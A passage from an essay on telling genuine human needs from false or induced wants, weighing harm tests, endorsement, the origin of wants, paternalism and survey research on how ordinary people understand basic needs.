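Doyal and Gough's account improves considerably on a bare list of needs. But they can say which features matter only because researchers have studied what happens to people who lack them, so they rely on the harm test. McLeod adds that abstract descriptions can hide important differences, such as those between the nutritional needs of a pregnant woman and a middle-aged man with a heart condition.

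The distinction between needs and satisfiers is still useful because it raises the question of how easily something else could replace a product. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wiggins thought the needs that matter morally are those that would be bad to leave unmet, are hard to change and have few substitutes. Bread has plenty of substitutes in any supermarket, but a social network that all of a student's friends use may have none. A company can therefore make people need its product by removing the alternatives.

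### Using several tests together

Perhaps no single test has to succeed. Regulators could judge wants by several signs, none of them decisive, as doctors do when they diagnose many illnesses. People may already think about needs this way. In *The typicality effect in basic needs* (2022), Pölzler and Hannikainen found that people classified typical basic needs more quickly than atypical ones. This suggests that people compare a candidate with familiar examples, such as food and water, instead of checking it against a definition. If so, looking for a simple definition may be futile.

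Psychologists have also proposed combining criteria. Martela (2025) sets three criteria for the elements of positive psychological functioning, which he takes to include basic psychological needs. He also distinguishes how well a person is doing from the psychological factors that explain it. This matters for AI companions because a user can report feeling better without gaining anything that would keep them well.

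Combining tests helps most when they go wrong for different reasons. If five tests are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If they always go wrong together, the majority will be right only 70 per cent of the time, no better than a single test.

A successful product can make several tests give the wrong result at once. Someone who has used a social network since childhood may approve of it on reflection, say that it satisfies them and be lonely without it. The network then passes three of the five tests, largely because that person grew up with it. A regulator should give more weight to agreement between tests that the company could not have influenced in the same way.

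Counting how many tests each case passes would also undervalue music, which clearly passes only two of the five but is well worth having. It would be better to use the tests for different purposes. Evidence of harm is the best guide to what people should not have to go without. Endorsement and long-term satisfaction are more useful for deciding which other wants to encourage.

### Does it matter where a want came from?

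An ancient drive behind a product does not excuse the harm it does, and who created the demand may seem irrelevant if the product makes people's lives better. The political philosopher David Miller counts literacy as a need in any technologically advanced society, although nobody needed to read before writing existed. People created that need, but it would be absurd to call it false for that reason.

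Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, defends a similar view of adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. He doesn't say whether the usual examples are a problem, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive. One could say the same about induced wants. If a craving for slot machines is bad, it is because people lose money and time, whoever produced the craving.

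This is a persuasive account of which wants are worth satisfying, but anyone who holds that only the effect on welfare counts has to say what welfare is. Economists commonly treat people as better off when they get what they prefer. Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that people with false beliefs may prefer what is worse for them. Gough also criticises the preference approach and offers his theory of need as an alternative. If welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences, neither sales figures nor time spent on an app can measure it.

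While welfare remains hard to measure, the origin of a want is useful evidence of whether satisfying it is good for a person. A craving for something sweet may feel the same to a forager as to someone surrounded by shops, so people can tell how far to trust it only by asking who supplies the cues and what they hope to gain. If a company has tested hundreds of designs to increase viewing time, people have reason to check whether the viewing does them any good, though it may.

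People may also care where their wants came from. Voorhoeve notes that people care about which preferences they have, and uses this to argue against equating welfare with satisfying preferences. Origins also matter for deciding who should put things right, which is why the police will want to know who created the shopkeeper's need to pay for protection.

### Who decides which wants are false?

Calling a want false usually means overruling the person who has it. Critics of appeals to need fear that officials or experts will impose their own tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from James Griffin, in which a group of scholars must choose between a library extension and exercise equipment. The equipment would serve their need for health, while the extension would serve an aim particular to scholars. Yet it would be odd to insist on the equipment if they preferred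 the extension.

The scholars in this example understand both options, and nobody has manipulated them, so Griffin's point is a weaker defence of wants that depend on hidden oven hoods or endless feeds. It does show that even a real need shouldn't automatically override an informed want.

Harry Frankfurt's later work gives another reason for caution. In 1984 he distinguished desires people could choose not to have from desires they can't get rid of, such as addictions. He argued that people come to harm if they can't get what they need to satisfy the second kind. A regulator might therefore be right that a company created a craving and still hurt people by suddenly removing the product.

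The usual reply to the charge of paternalism is that the people whose needs are in question can help decide. Max-Neef classes paternalism as a satisfier that protects people at the expense of their understanding, participation and freedom. He recommends workshops, which might bring together about 50 people for two days. Participants list whatever prevents their society from meeting each need and agree on the most important obstacles. If there is time, they also describe the society they would like and look for ways to reach it. At a workshop in Bogotá in 1987, 50 university officials and academics concluded that fear was the underlying problem in Colombia's violent society.

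Discussions like this can reveal things that a committee of experts would miss, but they don't guarantee good judgement. When about 40 British business people and activists listed obstacles to idleness, they included television, advertising and the telephone, along with parents and teachers. Workshop participants may not be typical of the public, and a majority can be as paternalistic towards a minority as any official. Optional remedies, such as the app that let smartphone users limit their own use, don't require anyone to overrule anyone else.

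Surveys can reach more people than workshops. In *Broad, subjective, relative*, Pölzler, Tomabechi and Hannikainen asked English speakers in Britain and the United States what makes something a basic need. They note that people may see an expert's definition as paternalistic or elitist. In earlier research, 95 people gave examples of basic needs. All mentioned food, 84 mentioned water and 69 shelter, but only 22 mentioned companionship and 20 love.

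In one of the later studies, 314 people chose between pairs of opposed statements. The results below come from the participants whose statements were about what basic needs must or could be like.

| Statement about basic needs | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| People could sometimes be mistaken about them | 90% |
| They must be more than something people just want | 81% |
| Meeting them must help people survive | 73% |
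| Meeting them must help people grow or live well | 54% |
| Meeting them must prevent serious harm | 43% |
| They could not differ from one culture to the next | 12% |

The result for harm is awkward for philosophers such as Wiggins, who define absolute needs in terms of harm. But people's answers varied with the method. In another study, which asked about an unspecified thing, X, participants on average denied that a basic need has to be necessary for survival. Pölzler and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have found such abstract questions difficult.

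Fewer than one person in five agreed that basic needs are independent of what individuals believe, and a similarly low share agreed that they are independent of what cultures believe. This is hard to reconcile with the 90 per cent who thought people could be mistaken about their needs, since nobody could be mistaken if believing in a need were enough to create it. Pölzler and colleagues suggest that participants may have held both views with qualifications. Still, most ordinary speakers evidently don't think a person's own opinion settles what that person needs, so the idea of a mistaken want is less an invention of experts than critics of paternalism might suppose.

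The answers may also depend on who would have to pay. In earlier research, Pölzler and Hannikainen found that people with higher incomes had narrower ideas of basic needs than people with lower incomes. This may be because richer people are more likely to have to pay for other people's needs.
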